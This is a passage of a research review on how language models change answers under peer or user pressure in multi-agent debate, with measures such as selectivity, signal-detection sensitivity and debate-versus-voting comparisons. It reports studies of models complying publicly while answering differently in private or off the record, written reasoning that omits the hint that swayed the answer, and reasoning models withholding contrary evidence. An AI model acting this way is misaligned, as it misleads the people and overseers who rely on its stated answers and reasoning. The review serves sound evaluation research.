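SmolLM3-3B followed every suggestion, so its perfect correct-update rate is misleading by itself. Its selectivity, the difference between the rates at which it followed correct and wrong suggestions, was zero. A model that ignored every suggestion would also score zero, so Nee and colleagues recommend reporting both rates along with the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, have nearly the same selectivity, although one rarely abandons a correct answer and the other does so almost half the time.

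Gemma3-4B's negative score does not mean that it preferred wrong advice, because any move away from the correct answer counts as a wrong flip, even a move to an option nobody suggested, while only a move to the correct answer counts as an update. Instability therefore lowers the score, as it did in the example of random switching. Gemma3-4B was also very sensitive to wording. Nee and colleagues phrased each correct suggestion in three ways, and the model made the same decision about whether to change its answer under all three phrasings on only 7.8% of questions.

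Selectivity is also not enough to predict whether advice will make a model more accurate, because that depends on how many of its answers are already right. Kawada and Kellis's threshold for an adviser's reliability takes this into account. If the adviser is equally reliable on questions that the model gets right and wrong, the threshold is 34% for GPT-4o but 76% for Claude Sonnet 4, even though the latter has the second-highest selectivity in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 makes few mistakes for an adviser to fix and has many correct answers to lose, so a 70% reliable adviser would make it less accurate.

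### Separating good judgement from willingness to move

Another weakness of selectivity is that the score depends on a model's general willingness to change its answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates this willingness from the ability to tell when to change. It assumes that a decision-maker acts whenever the evidence is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes cases in which the decision-maker should act from cases in which it should not. The criterion is the position of the threshold.

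*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this theory to people who receive advice from an AI system. A hit means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. For a model that hears from peers, the hit rate H is its receptivity, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of correct answers that it abandons when its peers are wrong. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

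sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about 2 for 97.7% and about −1 for 16%. A sensitivity of zero means the model switches equally often whether or not it should, and a positive criterion means it is biased against switching.

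Suppose a model has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. Its sensitivity is 1 and its selectivity is 34 points. If it becomes much more willing to revise its beliefs, those rates might rise to 97.7% and 84%. Its sensitivity would still be 1, but its selectivity would drop to about 14 points. Someone who looked only at selectivity would conclude that the model's judgement had become worse.

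The next table applies the formulas to published average rates. The peers were unanimous groups of six for BenchForm and the study by Qu and colleagues, and groups of four for MMLU.

| Test | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchForm, Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| BenchForm, Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| MMLU, no added instruction | 59.6% | 25.1% | 0.91 | 0.21 |
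| MMLU, Reflection | 44.3% | 17.2% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| MMLU derivable subjects, no added instruction | 62.9% | 29.3% | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| MMLU derivable subjects, step-by-step reasoning | 72.5% | 22.1% | 1.37 | 0.09 |
| Qu and colleagues, no added instruction | 52.7% | 63.9% | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Qu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 32.5% | 36.5% | −0.11 | 0.40 |

Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 405B were about equally good at telling when they should switch, but Qwen2-72B was much more willing to switch, so it had both more hits and more false alarms. This greater willingness, rather than better judgement, explains why its selectivity is 27 points and Llama's is 19.

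On MMLU, reflection made the models more reluctant to switch and slightly less sensitive. Reasoning on the derivable subjects increased sensitivity by half a unit and left the criterion almost unchanged. In the study by Qu and colleagues, reasoning mainly made the models more reluctant to switch.

This analysis also helps explain the frontier. If an instruction changes only the criterion, the hit and false-alarm rates rise or fall together along a fixed curve. The curve looks almost straight over the short range that Hussain and Nielbo's methods covered. A method has to raise sensitivity to improve on that curve.

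The values in the table are rough. They come from rates averaged over questions and, in most rows, over very different models, which is not the same as averaging each model's sensitivity. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally in both kinds of case, which a single pair of rates cannot test. They break down at extreme rates, such as SmolLM3-3B's rates of 100%, which have no finite z. We therefore cannot tell from them whether the model could distinguish right from wrong suggestions. It may have had some ability to do so, but a threshold so low that this never affected its answers.

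Another difficulty is that hits come from questions the model initially got wrong, while false alarms come from questions it initially got right. A model can therefore have positive sensitivity just because it is less sure of its wrong answers, without evaluating its peers' messages. The rational agent at the start of this section has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, for a sensitivity of about 1.1, although it never considers whether the peer's answer is plausible.

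A researcher can test whether a model judges the answer itself by suggesting right and wrong answers to the same questions. The study by Qu and colleagues allows this comparison for questions that its four models initially got wrong. About 53% of the models' answers changed to the right answer when six peers agreed on it, and 56.8% changed to a wrong answer when six peers agreed on that. The second figure may be too low, because the researchers chose the wrong answer at random and sometimes picked the one the model had already given. On these questions, the models were no more likely to accept a right answer from their peers than a wrong one.

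## Evidence from private answers, confidence and written reasoning

Researchers examine language models' private answers, confidence and written reasoning for signs of whether the models learned something from a discussion or merely went along with it. They look for signs similar to those in people. A person who has learned something usually still believes it the next day, is about as sure of it as the evidence allows, and can explain why, while someone who merely went along may return to the old answer once the others have left.

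Researchers can't tell whether a model learned something or only complied by deleting the discussion and asking again. The model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so it will give its usual answer either way. Researchers therefore leave the discussion in the prompt and change who will see the reply. In most of these studies, a private answer is one that no peer will read, but the peers' messages can still influence it.

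### Private answers

If a model answers C in front of its peers but B in private, that is good evidence of compliance, because its answer depended on the audience, which has no bearing on the correct answer. If it answers C both times, it may have learned from its peers or given their answers too much weight, and we can't tell which from the private answer.

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, ran an early version of this test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Five copies, each playing a person of a different nationality, individually answered a survey question about international relations, debated it together, and then answered again in private. Of the copies that began as the only dissenter in their group, 46% changed their private answer, usually to the group's.

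The other dissenters kept their original answer in private but had given a different one during the debate 73% of the time. The figure was higher, at 84%, for copies that kept their answer in groups that had agreed from the start. Compliance with an opposing majority therefore can't explain most of the difference between what GPT-3.5 said in the debate and what it said afterwards.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, because each model answered both publicly and off the record at the same point in the conversation. Two copies of a model played people with a decision to make, such as whether to submit a manuscript. The public and off-the-record answers differed about 3% of the time in the basic scenario and about 40% when the prompt gave one character a reason to please the other, such as a future grant. The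 rate was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Only the audience differed between the two answers, so the change of audience explains the gap. But the prompt described someone with a career to protect, and a model that plays this part well should be more guarded in public. The result may not carry over to a model that is checking another model's arithmetic. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also caution that off-the-record answers do not reveal what a model believes.

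*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) also reports that models conform more when they vote by name than by secret ballot. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes groups in which most members privately disagree but publicly conform, and reports conformity rates of 64% to 94% across eight models.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the reverse. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question, such as where a painter was born, for 16 rounds. In some runs, the researchers instructed three of the ten to keep arguing for the same false answer. After each round, they privately asked the other seven for their answers. These seven gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Without the three planted copies, 0.6% of copies ended with the false answer.

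The private replies might only have summarised the discussion, so Huang and colleagues asked the copies again, this time for their own views. The copies kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1% of cases. They could also distinguish their own view from the group's, since in 13.7% of cases a copy gave the true answer as its own but said the group had settled on the false one.

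The copies had therefore accepted the false answer in private, but this does not mean that the evidence justified it. On one question set, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Tencent's Hy3 each knew 85% of the answers before any discussion. After discussions with three planted copies, gpt-oss-120b ended with the false answer on 80% of the facts it had known, compared with 25% for Hy3. The two models faced the same kind of evidence, so they probably did not both weigh it correctly.

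The false answer also spread among the ordinary copies. A copy that had not yet adopted it did so in the next round 9% of the time if no other ordinary copy had, and 66% of the time if at least five had. Part of this rise may have occurred because copies were easier to mislead on some questions than on others. To the extent that copies were swayed by how many others had adopted the answer, they were making a mistake, because those others had all heard it from the same three sources.

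Whether a model keeps its dissent in private affects what the group can do later. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled a team that starts with nearly everyone wrong. Let c be how often agents state the majority's answer when their own private answer differs, and let a be how often their private answer then moves to the majority's as well. Let γ be the net rate at which agents who see dissent move toward the correct answer. The correct minority grows only if

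c < γ / (γ + a).

If γ is 0.3 and a is 0.5, the minority grows only if agents hide their dissent less than 37.5% of the time. If a is 0.1, the limit rises to 75%, because most agents who hide the correct answer still have it and can state it later. In tests on nine models, the further a team's rate of hidden dissent was above this limit, the less the team gained from discussion.

### Traces of the original answer in a model's activations

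Researchers can also look inside the model instead of asking it. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain before answering Madrid. The model first answered correctly alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

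Just before the second answer, Ni and Zou examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, using a method that translates them into the words the model is disposed to produce. Their score is the rate at which the original intermediate step ("Spain") ranked among the top 100 words in selected layers, minus the same rate for an unrelated entity. A score of zero means no trace of the original step beyond chance. The table gives scores for cases in which the model switched to the peers' answer.

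| Model | Switched, own answer shown | Switched, own answer hidden | Score, own answer shown | Score, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With their earlier answer hidden, all four models still represented the original step while giving the peers' answer, so they must have worked that step out again from the question. Ni and Zou do not claim that the models still believed their original answer. A model can reasonably change its mind and still keep a trace of its original answer. The rational agent that started at 60% and switched to its peer's answer still gave its original answer a 39% chance.

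Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the trace to test whether it could affect the answer. This brought back the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. Strengthening the trace had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

The absence of a trace is even weaker evidence. In another test, a coordinator ordered the models to give a particular answer regardless of what they believed. The score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other three models, although the order gave them no reason to change their minds.

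### Confidence after a change of answer

A model that switches for good reasons may still not be very confident in its new answer. Under the odds rule, an agent that is 65% confident in B on a two-option question should switch to C when a peer with 70% reliability answers C, but it should be only 56% confident in C. Evaluators should therefore check whether a model's confidence after a switch fits the evidence, rather than treat low confidence as a sign of mere compliance.

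Qu and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 before and after seeing six peers' answers. If the peers were independent, a model should be more confident in an answer that all six share than in one that three or fewer support. Instead, confidence fell slightly more when the peers were unanimous. Among harmful flips, it fell by an average of 0.46 points when the peers were unanimous and 0.39 when they were divided. Among beneficial flips, the average drops were 0.45 and 0.22 points, respectively.

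These differences are weak evidence that the models were complying. The difference for beneficial flips comes entirely from Mistral-7B, whose confidence rose by 0.28 points with divided peers but fell by 1.47 with unanimous ones. In the other three models, confidence fell less when the peers were unanimous. The two conditions also include different questions, because the models changed some answers only when their peers were unanimous.

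The ratings may partly reflect the tone of the conversation. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, reported confidence fell by an average of 2.93 points. This drop is more than six times as large as any of the four average falls above, although the peers' uncertainty might suggest that the question is hard.

### What debate changes

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured expressed agreement, probabilities and answers in the same debates. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Before each turn, a model received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to challenge the other's position, or no instruction about tone. It then wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and recorded its current answer,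 which its peers never saw.

| Layer | What Qian measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Replies rated as strong agreement | 70.7–96.3% with friendly instructions, 9.5–19.3% with hostile ones |
| B | Replies in which an outside model's rating matched the writer's | 81.8–92.2% |
| C | Turns on which a model changed its answer (groups of two) | 4.1–5.2% |
| D | Change in the probability of the model's existing answer after a peer objected | +3.0 points for Qwen3.8-27B, −1.3 for Inkling |
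| E | Cases in which the final answer matched the initial one | 92.2–96.6% |

The instructions changed what the models said much more than they changed the answers. Qian also secretly told one model in a pair to oppose the message it was answering. The other model leaned toward disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%, but changed its answer in only 7.7%, up from 6.4%.

The second model's disagreement may still have been sincere. The rating describes agreement with the peer's latest message, so a model that keeps its view should disagree more often when its peer starts arguing against that view. Concessions were usually sincere. In the few cases where a model strongly agreed with a peer's objection, it changed its answer every time in groups from a single model family and 55% of the time in mixed groups.

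The probabilities in layer D are hard to interpret because the models' prompts included their earlier answers. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen answer a probability of 45.9% when prompted with the question alone and 93.0% when the prompt also included its own answer. As with Gemma 3 in the latitude experiment, the second figure partly reflects a tendency to repeat an answer, which could hide a real loss of confidence.

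Qian therefore also asked models to rate their earlier written position from 1 to 7. After the forced opposition, Qwen3.8-27B's rating was 5.54, compared with 6.76 when neutral text replaced the argument. The argument weakened the model's support for that position without changing its answer. Inkling's rating fell only from 6.99 to 6.79.

The models may also have changed few answers because they had little to disagree about. Without an instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered. There were no correct answers, so the low rates of change should not be expected on factual questions.

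### Written reasoning

When a model reworks a problem and reaches a different answer, it has a reason for the change that doesn't depend on trusting its peer. Huang and Zhang looked for this kind of recomputing in the arithmetic part of SycoLens, where a user rather than a peer disagreed. They counted a reply as recomputing if it contained at least three intermediate values.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recomputed in 15% of its replies when the user didn't object, and in 70% to 91% after four of the six civil objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recomputed replies ended with the correct answer. When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, the objection's effect was 51 percentage points larger on Sonnet's wrong answers than on its correct ones. Most of its changed answers were therefore corrections, even though the user had given no evidence.

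By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer after the same opinion in 98% of the replies that contained no written work, and the objection made it abandon correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one reply, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, incorrect value.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tested models with peers instead of a user and found that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to a wrong majority. The same experiments varied group labels that carry no information about the answer, such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green", which helps show whether reasoning also makes models less sensitive to irrelevant social cues.

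| Wrong majority | Conformity, direct answers | Conformity, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

With reasoning, neither kind of label made a statistically clear difference on average, partly because conformity was lower overall. A majority from the model's own group raised conformity by about a quarter without reasoning and about a fifth with it. The effect of another group's majority shrank more, from a 43% reduction in conformity to a 17% reduction. Because the majorities were always wrong, we can't tell from these results whether reasoning made models less willing to accept correct answers, as it did in the study by Qu and colleagues.

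Models that reason can still be swayed by their peers. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models hid their dissent less often than other models, but that their private answers moved to the majority's more often. Turning reasoning off in the same models reduced this private movement and increased the teams' gains from discussion. The reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own answers and withhold contrary evidence.

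A more general objection is that written reasoning may omit the real cause of an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These are older models, and the hints did not come from peers, but if the rates were similar for peer influence, a researcher relying on written reasoning would miss most cases of it.

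A derivation that never mentions the peers could still depend on them. To check, a researcher can give the model each question twice, with peers who say C in one run and D in the other. If the model derives C in the first run and D in the second more often than its answer changes between two runs without peers, the peers are influencing its derivations. A model that solves the problem itself each time should usually reach the same answer in both runs.

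## Why rising agreement is a poor sign of a good debate

Suppose five agents answer two-option questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on 52% of the questions, because both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. Now a randomly chosen agent copies the answer of another randomly chosen agent, and this repeats until all five agree. Pairwise agreement rises to 100%, but expected accuracy stays at 60%.

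Accuracy stays the same because copying spreads mistakes as often as it corrects them. If three agents are right and two are wrong, the chance that a right agent copies a wrong one is 3/5 × 2/4, and the chance that a wrong agent copies a right one is 2/5 × 3/4. Both are 30%.

A majority vote before any copying would have been right 68.3% of the time. After the copying, all five agents give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, so the copying destroyed information. If all five had instead adopted the majority's first answer, they would also have agreed fully, but they would have been right 68.3% of the time. Someone who saw only the rise in agreement could not tell the two groups apart.

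### Beliefs as counts

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that a less crude kind of debate can also leave accuracy unchanged. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with 3 counts for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one has a 60% belief in the correct answer and gives it 60% of the time. In each round, the agent reads its own and its neighbours' latest answers and adds one count for each.

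Suppose five such agents all read one another's answers. If four of them answer correctly, every agent's counts become 7 and 3, and its belief in the correct answer rises to 70%. If only two answer correctly, the counts become 5 and 5, and the belief falls to 50%. On average three of the five are correct, so the expected belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 60%.

More generally, let S be an agent's total count, p its belief in the correct answer, n the number of answers it reads, and m the average belief of the agents who gave them. Its expected belief after the round is

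(S × p + n × m) / (S + n).

An agent's expected belief after an update equals its current belief p whenever the group's average belief m equals p, which is the symmetry condition in the theorem. Identical agents who all read one another always meet this condition, because they add the same counts and so remain identical. Agents that differ may not meet it. In a group that averages 70%, an agent at 50% will rise on average and an agent at 90% will fall. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief still has no expected change if all agents read one another and start with the same total count.

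The theorem is about individual beliefs, and the accuracy of a vote can fall while they stay level. In the example with counts of 3 and 2, one round of debate raises pairwise agreement from 52% to 54.4% and lowers the accuracy of a majority vote from 68.3% to 66.7%. All five agents have read the same answers, so they now tend to be wrong together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, describe this as a loss of voters. If ρ is the correlation between agents' answers, their bound on the vote's error treats N agents as

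N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.25 are then worth 2.5.

Choi and colleagues call their result a martingale, but it differs from the martingale property of a rational agent's beliefs. That property averages over the messages the agent thinks it might receive. Choi and colleagues average over the answers the agents actually give, and they track belief in the correct answer, which the agents don't know. Good evidence should raise that belief. For example, when a calibrated agent that is 80% confident hears from an independent peer that is right 70% of the time, the average probability it gives to whichever answer is correct rises from 68% to 71.5%.

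The agents in the count model follow Bayes' rule, but they use it to estimate how often the group gives each answer. Adding counts is a sound way to do this, but the counts don't measure how reliable the group is, so an agent cannot learn from them which answer is right.

### Debate compared with voting

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting by running groups of five copies of a small open-weight model on seven benchmarks. In the debates below, every copy read all the others' answers, and a majority vote after the last round decided the group's answer.

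| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate for two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate for five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting's lead for Qwen2.5-7B comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and two rounds of debate 76%; the two methods were level on the other six benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, voting still led by about 2.5 points on those six. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and one round of debate scored within a point of each other on four benchmarks. Debate beat voting, 84.2% to 82.4%, when copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered medical questions in roles such as doctor and psychologist.

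The way answers are extracted for scoring can change whether debate or voting comes out ahead. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers from the models' text with an earlier study's method, debate beat voting on grade-school mathematics, 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the models to state the final answer in a fixed format, voting won, 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the benefit earlier work credited to debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read.

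The evidence for the theorem is weaker than the evidence for voting. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual copies as essentially flat from round to round. Qwen2.5-7B did stay at 80% on medical questions, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. The published figures also start at round 1, although the paper's notation labels the initial answers round 0. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 81.4% when it worked alone and 54.0% in round 1, so the figures may leave out the largest change. Even perfectly flat accuracy would not confirm that models add up counts, because it would result from any process in which as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

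### Two ways to break the symmetry

In the count model, correct and wrong answers carry the same weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each answer by the confidence its agent states. Suppose three of the five agents are right and add 0.8 of a count each, while the two wrong ones add 0.5 each. A belief of 60% in the correct answer then rises to 64%. If the weights are swapped, so that the wrong agents are more confident, it falls to 56%. Zhu and colleagues proved that expected belief in the correct answer rises as long as more confident answers are more often correct.

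Models' stated confidence often doesn't meet that condition, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to report calibrated confidence and to use it when revising. They also reduced agreement at the start of each debate by sampling ten answers and choosing the five that differed most. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%.

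The trained models' debates beat the untrained models' majority vote on all eight question sets for both Qwen and Llama, by about 2.5 points on average. Informative confidence, and not just training, seems to account for a good part of the improvement. Models that had the same varied start but learned only to pick the best answer, with no reward for calibrated confidence, did 2.0 points worse for Qwen and 1.3 points worse for Llama.

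Liu and colleagues add what they call private critique, an agent's own assessment of the answers it has read, which can shift the agent's expected belief. Suppose an agent has counts of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, a belief of 60%, and its critique adds two more counts. If it split them in line with its present belief, 1.2 would go to the correct answer and its expected belief would stay at 60%. If 1.6 go to the correct answer, its expected belief after reading five answers rises to 63.3%. Later rounds help less because each new count is a smaller share of the total, and the agents' answers meanwhile become more correlated.

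To improve this critique, Liu and colleagues trained a model by showing it two of its own solutions to a problem, often with different answers, and rewarding it for reaching the correct answer. They then tested five copies of the model on four sets of mathematics problems, comparing the copies' vote before and after one round of debate. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained only to solve problems alone, average accuracy was 54.2% before debate and 53.6% after. With the added training, debate raised average accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%. The gain was 0.2 points on the easiest set and between 4.6 and 8.0 points on the other three.

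*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the theorem of Choi and colleagues alongside one by Hu and colleagues, under which debate can beat a majority vote. Part of Hu and colleagues' argument is that agents do better in the next round when at least one agent has given an answer that strongly fits the truth. This also holds in the count model, where any correct answer adds a count to the right side. For debate to improve accuracy, though, a correct answer has to attract more agents than an equally common wrong one.

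### Better individual answers, same group answer

If debate turns a vote of three to two for the correct answer into five to nothing, two more members are right but the group's answer is the same. But if just one of the three correct members switches to the wrong answer, the group's answer becomes wrong. Debate therefore beats a vote taken beforehand only if it overturns wrong majorities more often than correct ones.

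Hao and colleagues measured the accuracy of both individual answers and majority votes with their five copies of GPT-4o. On the 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed, 42.17% of individual answers were correct after the copies reconsidered alone, and 45.87% after they read their peers' rationales, a difference of about 190 correct answers. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading rationales corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong.

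| Method | Accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after bare peer answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after peers' rationales | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Exchanging rationales used 57% more tokens than the no-peer control, with no measurable benefit to the group. The margin of error is ±0.59 points, or about 29 questions, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. If all 29 were disputed questions, the change would be almost 3 points on that subset. The copies also exchanged rationales only once and came from a single model, which limits how much information one could give another.

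Agreement can even rise while the group becomes less accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna define consensus as the share of a team's ten copies that give the most common answer. The table shows how debate changed consensus and team accuracy compared with the no-peer control.

| Model and questions | Change in consensus | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | +10.5 points | −2.2 points |
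| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | −12.9 points | −27.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | +21.1 points | −1.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | +8.4 points | −6.0 points |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | −0.6 points | −3.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | +15.6 points | −2.7 points |

Accuracy was lower with debate in all six cases, though the difference was not statistically clear for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest increases in consensus. By far the largest loss of accuracy came with a fall in consensus, so neither a rise nor a fall in consensus is a reliable sign of a good debate.

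Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that when copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated MMLU-Hard questions, at least one copy had the correct answer on 69.3% of them, but the team was right on only 45.0%. They treat the difference as correct knowledge that the team discarded. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since at least one of ten copies guessing independently among four options would be right 94% of the time.

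### Models that rarely move

Agreement can come from copying, but a low flip rate, meaning that a model seldom changes its answers, can also be a bad sign because the model may be paying no attention to its peers. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. They chose the dilemmas on which human commenters disagreed most. Both models gave a verdict at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's verdict and explanation and tried again, for up to four rounds.

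GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. When paired with GPT-4.1, Claude revised its first verdict in 28.2% of dilemmas and Gemini in 41.2%. These rates include the many dilemmas on which the models agreed from the start. Among the dilemmas on which they first disagreed, GPT-4.1 revised about 9% of its verdicts against Claude and 1% against Gemini, while Claude revised 83% and Gemini 89% against GPT-4.1.

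Agreement between GPT-4.1 and Gemini rose from 53.6% after the first round to 82.6% by the end, almost entirely because Gemini changed its verdicts. The outcome depended on which model was less willing to change. That was GPT-4.1, which initially found the writer not at fault in about 85% of the dilemmas. Without an answer key, we can't tell whether its verdicts were better than Gemini's. But it changed its verdict after only six of their 464 first-round disagreements, and it is hard to believe that none of the others gave it good reason to reconsider.

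GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when it and Claude took turns. If Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 usually went along, and nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round. If GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40% did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each verdict another model had already given in the current round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2, compared with 1.03 for Claude. But GPT-4.1's own earlier verdicts also multiplied its odds of repeating them by 8.3, the largest such effect for any of the models. Like Gemma 3 12B in the latitude experiment, it was easy to sway until it could see an earlier answer of its own. Judged by flip rate alone, it would have seemed stubborn in one format and compliant in the other.

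Frequent revision does not guarantee agreement either. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often, apparently because they moved to different verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B had the study's highest revision rate, 45%, and also failed to reach agreement most often. These older models did not reason before answering, and each debate ran only once, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

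### Measuring distance

An answer key usually sorts answers into right and wrong, which hides progress between two wrong answers. *Beyond Correctness*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses puzzles from the benchmark ConceptARC, in which the solution is a coloured grid, so a researcher can measure how far an answer is from the solution. If a model's grid had 30 wrong cells before it saw its peers' grids and 5 afterwards, the answer is still wrong, but a count of beneficial flips would miss the improvement.

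Models in this study were more likely to revise answers that were farther from the solution. When they revised a wrong answer, the new one tended to be closer to the solution, even if it was still wrong. Peers could also lead models to abandon correct answers, particularly when the peers' wrong answers were nearly right. That mistake is reasonable, because a nearly correct grid is harder to fault than one that is obviously wrong.

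A model can move closer to the solution without learning anything. If a grid has unusually many errors, the model's next attempt will probably have fewer, even if the model sees no peer's answer, so the distance measure needs a no-peer control as much as a flip rate does. Distance in cells may also be a poor measure of understanding, because a model can get all but one cell right with the wrong rule, or get most cells wrong by applying the right rule one row too low. The measure also can't be used for the dilemmas that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used, which have no correct solution.

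### Measuring influence and responsiveness

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of how the discussion went in debates without an answer key. Each agent states its position on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a language model judge rates the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. The first three measures use these ratings to give less weight to poorly argued changes in position.

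- Engagement is the average size of the agents' changes of position.
- Responsiveness is how often an agent moves closer to the others' previous average position.
- Influence asymmetry is how unevenly influence is spread, where an agent gains influence whenever another moves toward its previous position.
- Balance is high if the group converges gradually, and low if it converges all at once or swings back and forth.

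To calculate asymmetry, Pitre and colleagues turn the agents' influence into shares that add up to 1 and compute

asymmetry = 1 − H / log A,

where A is the number of agents and H is the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. Equal shares give 0, and a single agent with all the influence gives 1. Three agents with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.42.

On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, consensus had a rank correlation of only 0.17 to 0.20 with whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was 0.52 to 0.57 for the average of the four measures, with asymmetry reversed. The measures were most informative when the initial majority was wrong, which is when debate has a chance to beat a vote. In those cases, groups with high scores recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for groups with low scores.

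On political and planning questions, the four measures together identified the debate that human raters preferred in 70% to 75% of pairs, while consensus did little better than chance. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the raters were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence.

Responsiveness also comes close to rewarding conformity. An agent scores well for moving toward the group or, in the multiple-choice version, for switching to an answer that more of the others support. Only the judge's rating distinguishes a considered change from copying, and a model that copies can still write a fluent justification. Responsiveness fell by 31% when Pitre and colleagues told agents to agree without evidence, compared with 79% when they told agents to ignore one another. The measure also lacks a control in which agents answer without peers, so it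 includes changes that would have happened without the discussion.

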